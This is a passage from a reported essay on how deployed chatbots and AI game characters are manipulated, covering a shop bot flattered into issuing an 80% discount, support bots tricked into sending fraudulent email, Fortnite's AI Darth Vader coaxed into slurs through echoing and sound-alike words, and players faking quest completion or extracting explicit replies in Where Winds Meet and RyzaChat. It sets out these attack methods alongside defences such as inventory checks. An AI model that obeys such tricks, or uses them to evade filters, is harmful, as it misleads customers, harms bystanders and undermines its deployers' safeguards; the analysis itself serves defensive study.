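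The evidence for the McDonald's story is weaker. In April 2026, posts on LinkedIn and Instagram claimed that the burger chain's support assistant, supposedly named Grimace, was debugging Python for free. Fast Company noticed that the posts all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that McDonald's believed the images to be fraudulent. An anonymous source and a company's own investigation would be weak grounds for dismissing a well-documented exploit, but they are probably enough to dismiss one supported by a single reused image.

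A fake of this kind spreads as well as a real exploit because readers have almost no way to tell them apart. Anyone can edit a screenshot of a chat. If a reader tries the same question and gets a refusal, that doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, because the company may have patched the bot since, and a model can answer the same question differently on different days. The fakes also resemble real cases, such as White's Python script and Rufus's answers. The joke about cancelling a $20 subscription because a burger chain will do the work is also equally funny whether or not the screenshot is real.

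Restaurant chains have particular trouble with false stories online. Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem* describes a February post that misrepresented what Chipotle's chief executive had said about prices. Users reshared it 12,000 times before it reached Fox News. In the McDonald's case, X's chatbot, Grok, summarised the claim as trending news, with 1.6 million views.

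Dezendorf told Gizmodo that what he had done was "definitely not legal". The lawyers Gizmodo consulted were less sure. They thought a charge under the US computer-hacking law was very unlikely, because Pepper was free and open to the public and nobody had guessed a password. One compared what he did to taking too many free cheese samples. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, saw more risk in a section of the project page that showed others how to do the same to the bots of Home Depot, Sephora and other companies. Such an open invitation is evidence of intent, and it increases the number of companies that might sue.

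### When the bot can do more than talk

A bot that writes Python for a stranger wastes some computing power. St-Maurice worried more about what else a bot so easy to manipulate might do. That depends on what the deployer has connected it to.

The Russian site Championat tells the story of a British online shop whose owner had used a chatbot for more than six months without trouble. The bot answered questions and had no power to give discounts. One customer chatted with it for an hour about its mathematical ability, moved on to percentages, then to percentage discounts on an imaginary order, and acted impressed. The bot produced a code for 25% off and later raised the offer to 80%. The customer placed an order worth £8,000 before the discount and threatened to sue when the shop objected. The owner cancelled the order by hand. The story rests on the owner's account, and neither the shop nor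 the customer is named, so it's best treated as an illustration.

The story is a good illustration because the bot had only generated text that looked like a discount code. The code didn't exist in the shop's system, so a person could step in before the shop lost money. If the owner had let the bot create working codes, the same hour of flattery would have produced a valid one, as flattery can with game characters that hand out rewards.

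Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher at Intigriti, looked for support bots that do have such powers and presented his findings in 2026 at DEF CON 34, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) summarises them for small businesses. Many support bots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so De Ceukelaire could pose as a genuine customer and get the bot to write a fraudulent message and send it to anyone he chose. The message came from the company's real support address, so the recipient had no reason to suspect it.

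De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for a few weekends of this work. Companies normally pay such rewards only for flaws they accept as real, so the sum is better evidence of a real flaw than a viral screenshot is. It doesn't show how common the flaw is, because he chose his targets.

The victim here is a stranger who never used the chatbot, whereas Bakke targeted only the dealer. The fix is also different. Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, points out that even a bot immune to prompt injection could still be misused if it sent email for anyone who claimed to be a customer. Better model training wouldn't prevent that, so the deployer has to verify the sender in ordinary code. Heaton also recommends a second check, ideally by a person, on any action that moves money, data or access.

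A chatbot may also have access to customer records. For DEF CON 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity built a copy of a customer service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey and connected it to a test database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that they got it to output complete records. No real customer lost anything, but a company using such an agent can't simply remove its access to the records, because the agent needs them to do its job.

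### Does the promise bind the seller?

Bakke's one-dollar Tahoe and the 80% discount raise the same legal question. The case people usually cite in answer, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a poor fit because the customer had not tricked anyone.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. He bought two flights for C$1,630.36. But the chatbot's reply linked to a page that said the airline gave no such reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

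The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to show five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. What it told the customer was untrue or misleading.
3. It was negligent in saying so.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the bot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

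Bakke would have failed on the fourth point. He had told the bot what to answer, so he could hardly claim to have relied on the answer, and he had lost nothing. He might instead have argued that the bot had made a contract, a question that *Moffatt* doesn't address. But common-law courts generally won't let a buyer enforce an offer that he knows the seller didn't mean, and a new Tahoe for a dollar is a clear example. Business Insider said at the time that the deal wasn't binding, and Bakke never tested it in court. The British customer's hour of coaxing and Fraser's pretence of being a manager would count against them in the same way.

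*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. In a message to other lawyers that month, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases to follow (Hedley 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It's unclear whether the case involved a language model. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

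The cases that should worry sellers lie between Moffatt's and Bakke's. Suppose a customer haggles honestly and the bot offers 10% off without the authority to do so. The discount is small enough that he has no reason to suspect a mistake. If he relies on the offer to buy and the shop then charges him full price, his position is much closer to Moffatt's. A notice elsewhere on the site saying that the bot can't give discounts may not protect the shop, since the page with the correct policy didn't protect Air Canada.

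## Darth Vader in Fortnite: a word-by-word repair in public

On 16 May 2025 Epic Games released a version of Darth Vader in Fortnite that players could talk to. Unlike the shop chatbots, which had embarrassed their owners in writing, he spoke aloud, in one of the best-known voices in film. Vader, the villain of the Star Wars films, had returned to the game as an opponent in Battle Royale, the mode in which squads fight until only one is left. A squad that beat him could recruit him, and its members could then press a button and take turns talking to him.

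Epic Games called its AI Darth Vader an "experimental feature" in the launch announcement, *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), and suggested asking him about the Force or end-of-match tactics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the words, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice. Disney, which owns Star Wars, added that players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, would need a parent's permission.

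Epic replied publicly to individual clips of Vader, so readers can distinguish some of what happened from what players only claimed. For Chipotle's Pepper, readers have only a doubtful screenshot and a flat denial.

### The first morning

Within 90 minutes of the launch, people on X were sharing a clip of the streamer Loserfruit asking Vader a question about food that included a swear word. In Kotaku's transcript, he paused, repeated the word and told her that "such vulgarity does not become you". ComicBook.com's *Fortnite AI Darth Vader Just Dropped an F-Bomb* pointed out in his defence that he was only repeating players' words. This was echoing, the same exploit that had brought down Tay, though Vader scolded the player as he repeated the word.

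In a second clip, posted by a user called GasSpares, Vader seemed to use a homophobic slur. He mentions "the lexicon of carcinogens" just before the word, so PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader and—surprise—players immediately tricked him* (2025) infers that the player had probably asked for British slang for cigarettes. The most common such word is also an American slur for gay men.

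Fortnite's account on X answered both clips. It said of the swearing that Epic had pushed a hotfix immediately. On the second clip, it explained that Vader had been replying to a prompt around "carcinogens" and that a hotfix should stop him from responding that way. PC Gamer's times and Epic's statements give this order of events:

| Time on 16 May (US Eastern) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The talking Vader goes live | PC Gamer |
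| By 8:30 | The clip of the echoed swear word circulates | The clip, and Epic's reply to it |
| By about 9:00 | The first hotfix is live | Worked out from Epic's statement that it took 30 minutes |
| About 9:10 | The clip of the apparent slur appears | The clip; Epic acknowledged the exchange but did not call it a slur |
| 11:19 | Epic announces the first hotfix on X | Epic's post |
| Same day | Epic announces a fix for "carcinogens" | Epic's post |

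The half-hour figure comes from a statement Epic gave to a Kotaku reporter, which Nintendo Life reprinted. Epic counted from when the swearing happened in the game, which must have been before 8:30. If that is right, GasSpares posted the second clip about ten minutes after Epic's first repair, although the player may have recorded it earlier.

Epic responded carefully to the second clip, acknowledging an unwanted reply without saying what the word was. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reported only that Vader "appeared to say" a slur. Epic's and the players' accounts can both be true. The model may have correctly answered a question about tobacco with a word that the squad heard as a slur.

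There is less evidence for the rest of the day's clips. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) also mentions racist slurs, but doesn't describe a specific clip containing one. It also lists sexual phrases and a joke about the criminal case against the rapper Diddy. The two replies from Fortnite that PinkNews prints don't address any of these.

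### How one word got past three safeguards

Vader had three layers of protection. The first was Gemini's safety settings, which developers can adjust. An Epic representative told Game File that the company had also built "system instructions and filters" to stop replies that broke its rules for players or could harm them.

Someone who looked through the game's code found some of the instructions. The subjects they covered included romantic and sexual language, politics, negative body image, human trafficking and child exploitation. According to Taylor-Hill's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite*, Vader also could not curse outright, mention V-Bucks (Fortnite's currency), repeat too many lines from Disney or Star Wars, or discuss harming children. The last rule kept him from discussing part of his own story, because he kills children in one of the films.

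Epic's statements don't explain why all three layers failed to block a common swear word, but the clip suggests some reasons. Safety settings like Gemini's cover broad kinds of harm, such as harassment. Vader was scolding a player for bad language, and software that judges the meaning of a whole sentence might well find that harmless.

The system instructions had a different weakness. Vader was quoting someone else's curse, and a rule against swearing may not make clear that it covers quotation. The persona also encouraged quoting, because a haughty commander would naturally rebuke a rude subordinate, and repeating the offending words is an easy way to do it.

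The failure of the filters is harder to explain. A plain list of banned words blocks a word no matter who said it first, and this word would have had its ordinary spelling. Perhaps Epic's filters checked meaning rather than spelling, or that form of the word wasn't on the list. Or part of the reply may have reached the voice software before the check finished. A missing entry would best fit the speed of the repair, since a programmer can add one in minutes.

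### What a blocked word leaves open

Epic didn't say what its hotfixes changed. Half an hour is enough time to add a word to a list or a sentence to a system prompt, but far too little to retrain a model and test the result, so the first repair was almost certainly narrow. Epic made the second in response to one clip about one subject. Taylor-Hill describes Epic patching slips as they turned up while players found others.

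The trouble with blocking words in a talking character is that the filter checks spelling and the player hears sound. Let B be the list of blocked spellings, and let p(x) be the sound that the voice software makes from a text x. Then:

- the word block stops x if x ∈ B;
- the company wants to stop x if p(x) = p(b) for some b ∈ B.

Many spellings share one sound, so a filter that blocks one spelling of a word can miss many others that sound the same. A block on "knight" would let "nite" through, and listeners couldn't tell the difference. In a text chat the odd spelling would at least be visible, but the voice software pronounces it just like the blocked word.

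PC Gamer found evidence that players gave Vader a true sound-alike, an old schoolyard joke name that looks ordinary on paper but becomes a sexual phrase when said aloud. This kind of trick can get past a filter twice. When the system transcribes the player's speech, a name is the most natural reading of the sounds. The model then writes the name back, and the text contains nothing for a filter to flag.

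A company could instead convert each reply into phonetic symbols and check the sounds. That would catch "nite", but it would also catch innocent phrases that contain the same run of sounds, and English has plenty of those when the gaps between words are ignored.

Comparing sounds doesn't help with the cigarette slang, which is spelled and pronounced the same as the slur. The company has to either block both meanings or judge from the conversation which one the player meant. Blocking both does little harm here, because players don't need to discuss British cigarettes with Darth Vader. The problem is much worse for a bank whose chatbot rejects the bank's own name. An entertainment character can use a cruder filter than a shop's chatbot can, provided the filter doesn't block words that are necessary to the character's story.

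Other embarrassing lines contain no bad words. Vader told one user, who claimed to have asked whether he spoke Spanish, that it was a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders. In another clip, Vader stood near an officially licensed Jeep in the game and asked a player whether it was less inspiring than hoped. When the player said "yes", Vader said he saw little purpose in it. Game File wrote that such clips might be good marketing for Fortnite, but also a risk to any promises Epic had made to its marketing partners. To stop lines like these, a filter would have to recognise from their meaning that they insult Spanish speakers or a sponsor.

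Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) ban obscene text on creators' islands, including spelling variations "aimed at evading this rule". A human moderator can apply that to a spelling nobody has used before, because the test is the writer's intent. The rules also allow infrequent mild profanity and innuendo, but never hateful language. A block on a single word can't track how often a character has been mildly rude or detect hatred expressed in polite words.

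Speech also leaves less time for checking. A moderator can delete a written message before everyone has seen it, but once a character has spoken, the squad has heard it and may have recorded it. Yet each extra check delays the character's answer, and speed was still a problem a year later, when Epic Games told creators that its new talking characters responded more slowly than it expected the finished product to.

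### Making provocation cost something

Epic also set a penalty for players who kept trying to make Vader break his rules. The company told Game File that he would eventually leave their squad and that they could not recruit him again in the same session.

This penalty matters in the game because the squad had to beat Vader to recruit him, and one player's joke could deprive everyone of a strong ally. It is also narrower than Microsoft's earlier cap on Bing Chat, which cut short every long conversation, friendly or not. Game File saw no sign that Epic limited how many questions players could ask or charged for them, even though each reply presumably cost the company money. Epic declined to discuss the costs.

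Vader leaves after repeated attempts, a penalty that works best against people who wear a character down by repetition. It does much less to stop someone who needs only one line for a clip. Loserfruit's question, for example, worked as soon as she asked it. The penalty also depends on the system recognising an attempt, so a joke name that the software mistakes for an ordinary one would not count. And the player can start a new session and try again.

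Players could report a line with a button in the voice channel. Disney said that nobody stored the audio or transcripts of conversations with Vader. This was good for privacy, especially with children playing, but it presumably meant that Epic couldn't search old conversations to see how often a trick had worked, and had to rely on reports and public clips. A player who had spent ten minutes getting Vader to swear was unlikely to report it, though someone else in the squad might. The clips therefore served as some of Epic's testing, with the results visible to everybody.

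Epic left the feature off by default for children until a parent or guardian consented, but anyone could still hear the clips on social media.

### Consent from a family, a complaint from a union

Players wanted the clips because Vader spoke in Jones's voice. Before he died, Jones reportedly signed over the rights to it in an agreement with Disney, which Nintendo Life dates to 2022. He also worked with Respeecher, a Ukrainian company, on a younger version of his voice for a Star Wars television series. In the launch announcement, his family wrote that he had wanted fans of all ages to keep experiencing Vader.

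That consent covered a voice, but the family couldn't review the lines because they didn't exist yet. Respeecher had earlier recreated a dead actor's voice for an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077, also with the family's agreement. A family can at least ask to read a game's written dialogue first, but with a generative character they have to trust the company's guardrails. PC Gamer's writer suspected that fans coaxing slurs out of a copy of his voice was not what Jones had hoped for, and found the result disrespectful regardless of the rights he had signed away.

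On 19 May, three days after the launch, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such complaints. The charge was against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract for Fortnite. SAG-AFTRA said it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control digital copies of themselves. But it said Llama had not given notice or bargained over terms before using AI to replace the work of other actors, who had matched Vader's rhythm and tone in earlier games.

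According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the union alleged that Llama had "failed and refused to bargain in good faith" over the previous six months. The law firm Proskauer (2025) also saw the dispute as more about process than technology. The family's permission therefore didn't answer the charge, because an estate can license a voice but can't waive other actors' right to bargain over work they used to do.

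Union members were also on strike against video game companies at the time, mainly over AI. The AI Vader doesn't seem to have broken the strike, because the strike did not cover Fortnite. It ended on 9 July, when members approved a new agreement with 95% in favour, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025).

The union may have since withdrawn the charge. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) says that it had done so by 31 July, and links the withdrawal to the new agreement, which requires performers' consent for AI uses. But the article relies on posts on X, one of them from a well-known Fortnite leaker, and notes that neither the union nor Epic had confirmed the withdrawal. A withdrawal so soon after the settlement is plausible, and would mean that the board never decided whether Llama had to bargain before using AI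 to voice Vader.

### From one Vader to everyone's characters

Unlike Microsoft, which took Tay offline, Epic kept Vader in the game after the first day's trouble. But Vader was part of only one Star Wars season, so Epic didn't have to defend him against jailbreaks indefinitely.

Epic took the episode as a reason to improve the system and carry on. On 3 June 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, it demonstrated a tool that would let outside creators make their own talking characters. Epic Games (2025) called it the Persona Device and promised it for later that year. In an interview that month, reposted by TechYes, Epic's Saxs Persson called the swearing a "learning experience". He said the company did its best on day one, but that it was more important to have fixes ready as fast as possible. He promised creators the same safety tools that Epic had used for Vader.

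Epic released the tool as an experiment in April 2026, under the name "conversations". From 30 July, creators could publish islands that used it, and this time Epic had taken more care over the voices. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced consistent voices and personas for 36 Fortnite characters. Independent professional actors had recorded the voices and agreed to this use. Epic also planned to approach the guilds and the actors who had previously voiced Battle Royale characters. VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) noted that it was unclear from the word "independent" whether the actors belonged to a union.

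Epic Games has locked characters including Peely, Midas and Brite Bomber against editing, according to its *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*. The lock prevents creators from rewriting a well-known character to be offensive, but players can still try to talk the character into behaving that way.

A creator's persona has to suit the island's age rating, and creators who evade Epic's filters risk account bans, a far harsher penalty than losing Vader for a session. The difference makes sense because a creator's persona affects everyone who visits the island. Creators could probably recreate Vader's penalty using the values that the model can return to the game's code.

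According to Epic Games' undated documentation, a single parental control covers spoken and written communication with AI features across the company's products, and the characters answer only in English. Epic explained in its July release notes that creators can see what share of players talk to their characters and how many times each of those players does so. Those figures measure interest, and players trying to make a character swear would raise both.

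With Vader, Epic's staff had one character to watch, and strangers sent them the worst moments within the hour. A little-visited island has no streamer like Loserfruit, and its failures may never reach X, so player reports matter more there. Epic has made those reports more useful by collecting a text log of the conversation when a player reports a character, which it uses to improve the safeguards. It still doesn't keep players' audio. The log is enough evidence when a character has repeated a swear word, but if the complaint is about a joke name, the reviewer will have to read the name aloud to hear the problem.

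## Where Winds Meet and RyzaChat: players who talk game characters into rewards or sex

Players who trick an AI character in Where Winds Meet can get a present, as well as a clip to post like those of players tricking Darth Vader. Everstone Studio developed the free online game, and the Chinese company NetEase publishes it. It came out internationally in November 2025 and is set among wandering martial artists in China around the time of the Song dynasty. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported around 190,000 people playing at once on the PC store Steam.

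### Small tasks and small presents

Some of the minor characters appear to run on a language model. Players type or speak to them, and the characters describe their own actions in brackets. According to PCGamesN, a character may ask the player to hide some treasure, or to come back with more experience. If the player does so, the character becomes a friend and occasionally sends gifts.

Players soon found two ways to skip the work. A Reddit user, Hakkix, repeated the end of everything the character said as a question until the character expressed its gratitude and ended the conversation. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) also describes a quest that ended this way. Players named the method after Solid Snake, the hero of the Metal Gear games, who talks like that.

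Players' other trick was to write their own stage direction in brackets, saying the task was done. One player gave a character a nonexistent cat to see what would happen. PCGamesN says the brackets are certain to fool the characters, but its evidence is a Reddit thread where people posted their successes, and nobody seems to have counted the failures.

Here the user repeats the character's words, whereas Tay and Vader repeated their users' words. Repeating the character's words probably works because a language model continues a conversation in whatever way seems likely, and a long exchange about a buried chest with someone who seems to be listening often ends in thanks. The brackets probably work because people who write role-play together normally accept each other's stage directions as true. Unless the game gives the model information about what the player has done, the model has only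 the player's claims to go on.

Neither article quotes Everstone on how the quests work, so the underlying fault can only be inferred from what players saw. The simplest explanation is that the model judged from the conversation whether the task was complete, and the game used that result without checking its own records. Any game of this kind has those records because it has to track what each player is carrying.

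### A lost bell and two ways to judge it

Suppose a ferryman has lost a copper bell and asks the player to find it. The bell is in a chest up the river, and the reward is a jar of wine. If the model decides, the quest runs like this:

1. The system prompt tells the model to play the ferryman and to mark the quest as complete once the player has returned the bell.
2. The player, who has never left the jetty, writes in brackets that they hand over the bell.
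3. The model generates a grateful reply and marks the quest as complete.
4. The game gives the player the wine.

If the trade depends on the player's inventory, the game's code first checks the player's bag and passes the result to the model, so that the ferryman's reply is accurate. When the player offers the bell, the code exchanges it for the wine only if it is in the bag.

Let h be everything said so far, M(h) the model's verdict on it, and s the game's record of what the player is carrying. The two rules are:

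- model decides: give the wine if M(h) = "complete";
- inventory decides: give the wine if bell ∈ s.

The conversation h doesn't appear in the second rule, so nothing the player says can affect it.

| What the player does | Model decides | Inventory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the ferryman's words as questions | May get the wine | No wine |
| Writes in brackets that the bell is returned | May get the wine | No wine |
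| Brings the real bell | Usually gets the wine, unless the model misreads the conversation | Gets the wine |

A better model would reduce the problem but not remove it. If the model wrongly accepts one false claim in 20 and each attempt is independent, a player who tries n times has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 64% after 20 attempts, which take a few minutes to type. With the inventory rule, it stays at zero however many times the player tries.

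The model can still make the ferryman say something wrong. He might thank the player for a bell he never got, and the player would reasonably report that as a bug, but the player wouldn't get the wine.

Some tasks are harder to check than a missing bell. The game can turn "come back with more experience" into a minimum level. Riddles are harder because players used the brackets to make characters reveal the answers. A developer could keep the answer out of the prompt and have code compare the player's guess with a stored list, though the model may already know a famous riddle from its training. If the task is to console a widow or win an argument, code can't check whether the player succeeded. The developer can still limit what a player gains from a wrong judgment, such as by allowing one small gift per character.

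### Why Everstone may not need a fix

It is unclear whether Everstone has changed the quests. PCGamesN and Kotaku mention no fix, but both covered the game within weeks of its international release.

NetEase could reasonably leave the tricks alone. The gifts are occasional, and neither article describes another player losing anything. PCGamesN compares the game's business to selling costumes in Fortnite, so a present from a villager probably doesn't cost NetEase a sale. A fix would take work, because NetEase would have to connect each task to a record in the game and drop or rewrite the tasks that have none. A shop whose bot invents discounts has much more reason to act, because it can lose money on every order.

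This would change if players could sell the gifts to one another or use them to win fights against other players. One person could then run the same trick on hundreds of accounts, which would make what honest players had earned worth less.

### Sex, ketchup and a child that never existed

An inventory check doesn't help when a player wants the reply itself. Reddit user Oglokes24 steered one character into sexual role-play, apparently after telling her that her husband had died. Moderators of the game's Reddit forum removed his screenshot, but he later showed it to Kotaku, which found it fairly mild. He and the character both advanced the scene by describing their actions in brackets, the same technique used to fake a completed quest.

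Another player convinced a character called Zhao Dali that he had got the player's character pregnant, demanded child support, and then told him the child had died. PC Gamer reports this as comedy, and it may not count as a jailbreak, because it's hard to say which rule the player broke. Zhao Dali did stay partly within the game's historical setting. When someone asked what to cook with ketchup and potatoes, he pointed out that China had no tomatoes in the Song dynasty, but he suggested frying the potatoes, which China also lacked because both plants come from the Americas.

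PC Gamer hadn't seen the characters use a slur, and thought the game had so far avoided anything as bad as Fortnite's Darth Vader. If Everstone wanted to stop the sexual replies, it would have to use the weaker tools, such as a rule in the prompt or a filter on the text.

### Ryza, a character on loan

Zhao Dali's odd replies embarrass only the makers of his own game, but SpiralAI, a Tokyo start-up, had to answer to people outside the company when it released RyzaChat for phones in Japan on 25 August 2026. Ryza is the heroine of Atelier Ryza, a series of role-playing games about alchemy, and SpiralAI uses her under licence from the publisher, Koei Tecmo. Players gather materials, mix them, fight and run a shop by talking to Ryza instead of choosing commands from a menu. A separate mode is just for chatting.

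ASCII.jp's *フリーシナリオ型のAIチャット形式RPG『RyzaChat:AIライザと創るあなただけのひと夏の夢物語』が日本国内でサービス開始！* reports the promises SpiralAI made at launch. People drew all the artwork, supervised by the illustrator Toridamono. The voice software used audio that Yuri Noguchi, Ryza's voice actor in the original games, recorded specially for the app. Koei Tecmo supervised the setting, and the illustrator, the actor and the owner of the series all receive royalties.

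SpiralAI warned players within two days. Zotomayor (2026) reports in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* that the company had confirmed cases of prompt injection that got Ryza to give explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies. Other users had extracted character art and voice clips from the app's files. Pictures and videos of Ryza that SpiralAI hadn't made were also circulating, and the company suspected they were AI-generated.

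SpiralAI cited Article 8, Section 1 of its terms of service against the prompt injection. Zotomayor describes this as a ban on infringing intellectual property, for example by bypassing technical restrictions or using the generated messages for obscene purposes. The company treated the file extraction as reverse engineering, which the terms also forbid. It asked players to stop and said it would act with the "relevant authorities" in serious cases.

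That last phrase suggests the police more strongly in English than in Japanese. *「ライザAI」、配信開始2日で不正利用を警告* (梅林, 2026), a report on the news site ITmedia, gives the original wording as 関係各所, roughly "the parties concerned", which could mean Koei Tecmo or the app stores as easily as the police. The report mentions the threat right after the extracted files and doesn't list prompt injection among the company's complaints. The reporter separately observes that people on social media were trying to make Ryza say vulgar things or using her for purposes unrelated to the game. If the off-topic requests worked, Ryza had a capability leak like the ones in shop chatbots.

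### What a clause can and can't do

Terms of service give a company grounds to act against a user, for example by closing an account, but they don't affect what the model generates. They also deter some of these users much more than others.

The clause is easier to enforce against people who extract files. Extraction takes some skill, so probably few people do it, and it leaves copies of drawings and recordings that a website can take down. Typing something rude to Ryza takes seconds, and the player may never show anyone the reply. To enforce the clause against those players, SpiralAI would have to read private conversations. At launch it promised not to train its models on them, but that promise doesn't rule out reading them.

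Legal action would also be far more severe than Vader leaving a player's squad, but any particular player is far less likely to face it. SpiralAI would have to identify the player and decide it was worth pursuing a case against a fan of the series who may also be a paying customer. Neither the ITmedia report nor Zotomayor mentions a lawsuit or a closed account.

The warning evidently wasn't enough, because a month later SpiralAI announced new technical limits. It also said it had begun sending takedown requests to websites over altered or forged screenshots. This is a sensible use of legal pressure, since forged screenshots publicly mislead people about the product. But it doesn't address genuine screenshots of bad replies, and SpiralAI had already confirmed that Ryza had given some such replies.

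### Screening the players' words

On 29 September SpiralAI published a statement on how it would run the app, which Kaneko (2026), in *『ライザのアトリエ』チャットAIアプリ『RyzaChat:AI』、入力内容にも制限導入へ*, reported the same day. Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, lists the checks that were already in place:

- A "Game Master AI" reads the player's message first and removes inappropriate words.
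- SpiralAI has programmed the model that plays Ryza to avoid subjects unrelated to her or her world.
- The system deletes a reply that contains inappropriate expressions.

The system also keeps inappropriate material out of Ryza's long-term memory, so that a bad exchange can't influence later ones.

Players got round all this with prompt injection and similar methods, but Zotomayor doesn't say how. A player can rephrase a request to avoid blocked words, or try to mislead the Game Master, which is also an AI. The last check looks for bad expressions, so it can miss a reply that is far out of character but contains none. By then the app had also opened in the US, Taiwan, Indonesia and India and supported six languages, so a list of forbidden words would have needed a version for each language.

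SpiralAI said it would restrict what players could enter, starting with an October update to its AI model, and that it was considering a cap on message length. A cap would stop people from pasting in long ready-made personas like DAN, but not from typing a short stage direction in brackets. It would also affect players who like to write long, careful descriptions of their adventures, who are probably among the app's keenest users.

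It is unclear when the limits took effect. SpiralAI released version 1.2.0 on 8 October, but *『ライザのアトリエ』AIチャットアプリ『RyzaChat:AI』に、「チャイナドレス衣装」ついに実装* (Yamanaka, 2026) presents it as the update that added a Chinese dress for Ryza.

### A referee that is also a model

On 21 October SpiralAI began offering other developers SpiralLLM, the system behind RyzaChat. GameBusiness.jp's *SpiralAI、「AIライザ」開発から生まれた「SpiralLLM」提供開始* (2026) compares it to the game master in a tabletop role-playing game, who runs the story and decides the results of players' actions. Several specialised AIs share the job. One function looks for prompt injection used to cheat and messages that would break the fictional world, and leaves them out of the instructions sent to the Ryza model.

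The system also rebuilds those instructions for every reply and adds only the memories that seem relevant. This should make it harder to gradually talk Ryza out of her instructions over many turns, without cutting conversations short as Microsoft did with Bing. A single-message trick could still work.

RyzaChat players can also try to cheat, for example by announcing that a monster is dead. That claim alone should earn them nothing, because a dedicated AI decides who wins a battle and who gets an item based on the conversation so far, not just the player's latest message. Before the player sees a reply, another check compares it with the original games, the earlier conversation and the current state of the game. This is SpiralAI's own description, and GameBusiness.jp reports no independent test.

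Even if the dedicated AI works as described, it is still a model judging a conversation, like the first rule in the ferryman example but with a stricter judge. The inventory rule isn't easy to add either. It protected the ferryman's wine because the only way to get the bell was to open the chest. According to ASCII.jp, items that RyzaChat players get during a conversation go straight into their bags. If the judge accepts even one false claim, the game will record an item that the player never earned, and any later check in code will find it there.

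SpiralAI could still put more of the decision into code without giving up free conversation. According to ASCII.jp, each area of the map has its own materials, and exploring uses up stamina. The model could turn a player's sentence into a request for one item in one place, and code could then grant it only if:

item ∈ materials(place) and stamina ≥ cost

Players wouldn't be able to create treasure, however they phrased the request. SpiralAI may already do some of this. GameBusiness.jp describes its system as a mixture of specialised AIs and other processing, but doesn't specify which parts are ordinary code.

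### Harmless play or an injury to someone

The case for leaving players alone is strong in Where Winds Meet, because the developer invited them to say anything they liked to its characters. PCGamesN's writer prefers dialogue written by people but still found the tricks funny, and the players who tormented Zhao Dali were plainly enjoying the game. Nobody else hears the conversation unless the player posts it. Making the characters harder to trick wouldn't satisfy people who object to having AI characters at all, such as one who said on Bluesky that the chatbots had put them off downloading the game.

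Tricking a character into giving gifts is a little different, because a quest is supposed to take some effort. In a game played alone, a player who skips the quest is mostly the one who loses out.

SpiralAI can make a better argument for protecting Ryza. It says it won't tolerate attempts to "disparage or damage the integrity of the source material", which belongs to another company, Koei Tecmo. Koei Tecmo's writers gave Ryza an established personality over three games, and fans who see an obscene clip may not know or care that a player prompted the chatbot to produce it. Such clips could plausibly hurt Koei Tecmo, but nobody has published evidence that they have reduced the series' sales or driven away fans.

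The voice seems to me a more serious matter than the brand.

Noguchi is a working actor, and an explicit reply spoken in the app would sound like her. She agreed to let the software use her voice for Ryza, but presumably not for whatever a stranger could get Ryza to say. None of the reports quotes her. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees argued that harm begins only when the output reaches other people. By that standard, a private joke with Ryza does little damage unless a voice clip of it ends up on social media, where it may do a good deal.

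The fixes make the game worse for other players. SpiralAI advertised an adventure in which the player's own words decide what happens, and every limit on input reduces that freedom. A filter may also flag innocent messages, since players of a game about alchemy and fighting have good reason to discuss dangerous mixtures and killing things.

Deciding what to block will be harder in SpiralAI's next products. The company has announced a similar app about Sophie, the heroine of another Atelier game, and GameBusiness.jp reports that it also hopes to make romance games and everyday companions. Players are meant to flirt in a romance game, so its filters will have to allow affection but block whatever the character's owner considers too explicit.

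## AI toys: safeguards that weaken as the conversation goes on

AI toys are stuffed animals and small robots with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Most rely on language models designed for adults, so the toy company has to add whatever makes the toy suitable for a three-year-old. Unlike the players who knowingly broke a rule by coaxing obscene replies out of Ryza, a small child may ask a talking teddy bear where the matches are without knowing that the bear has rules about such questions.

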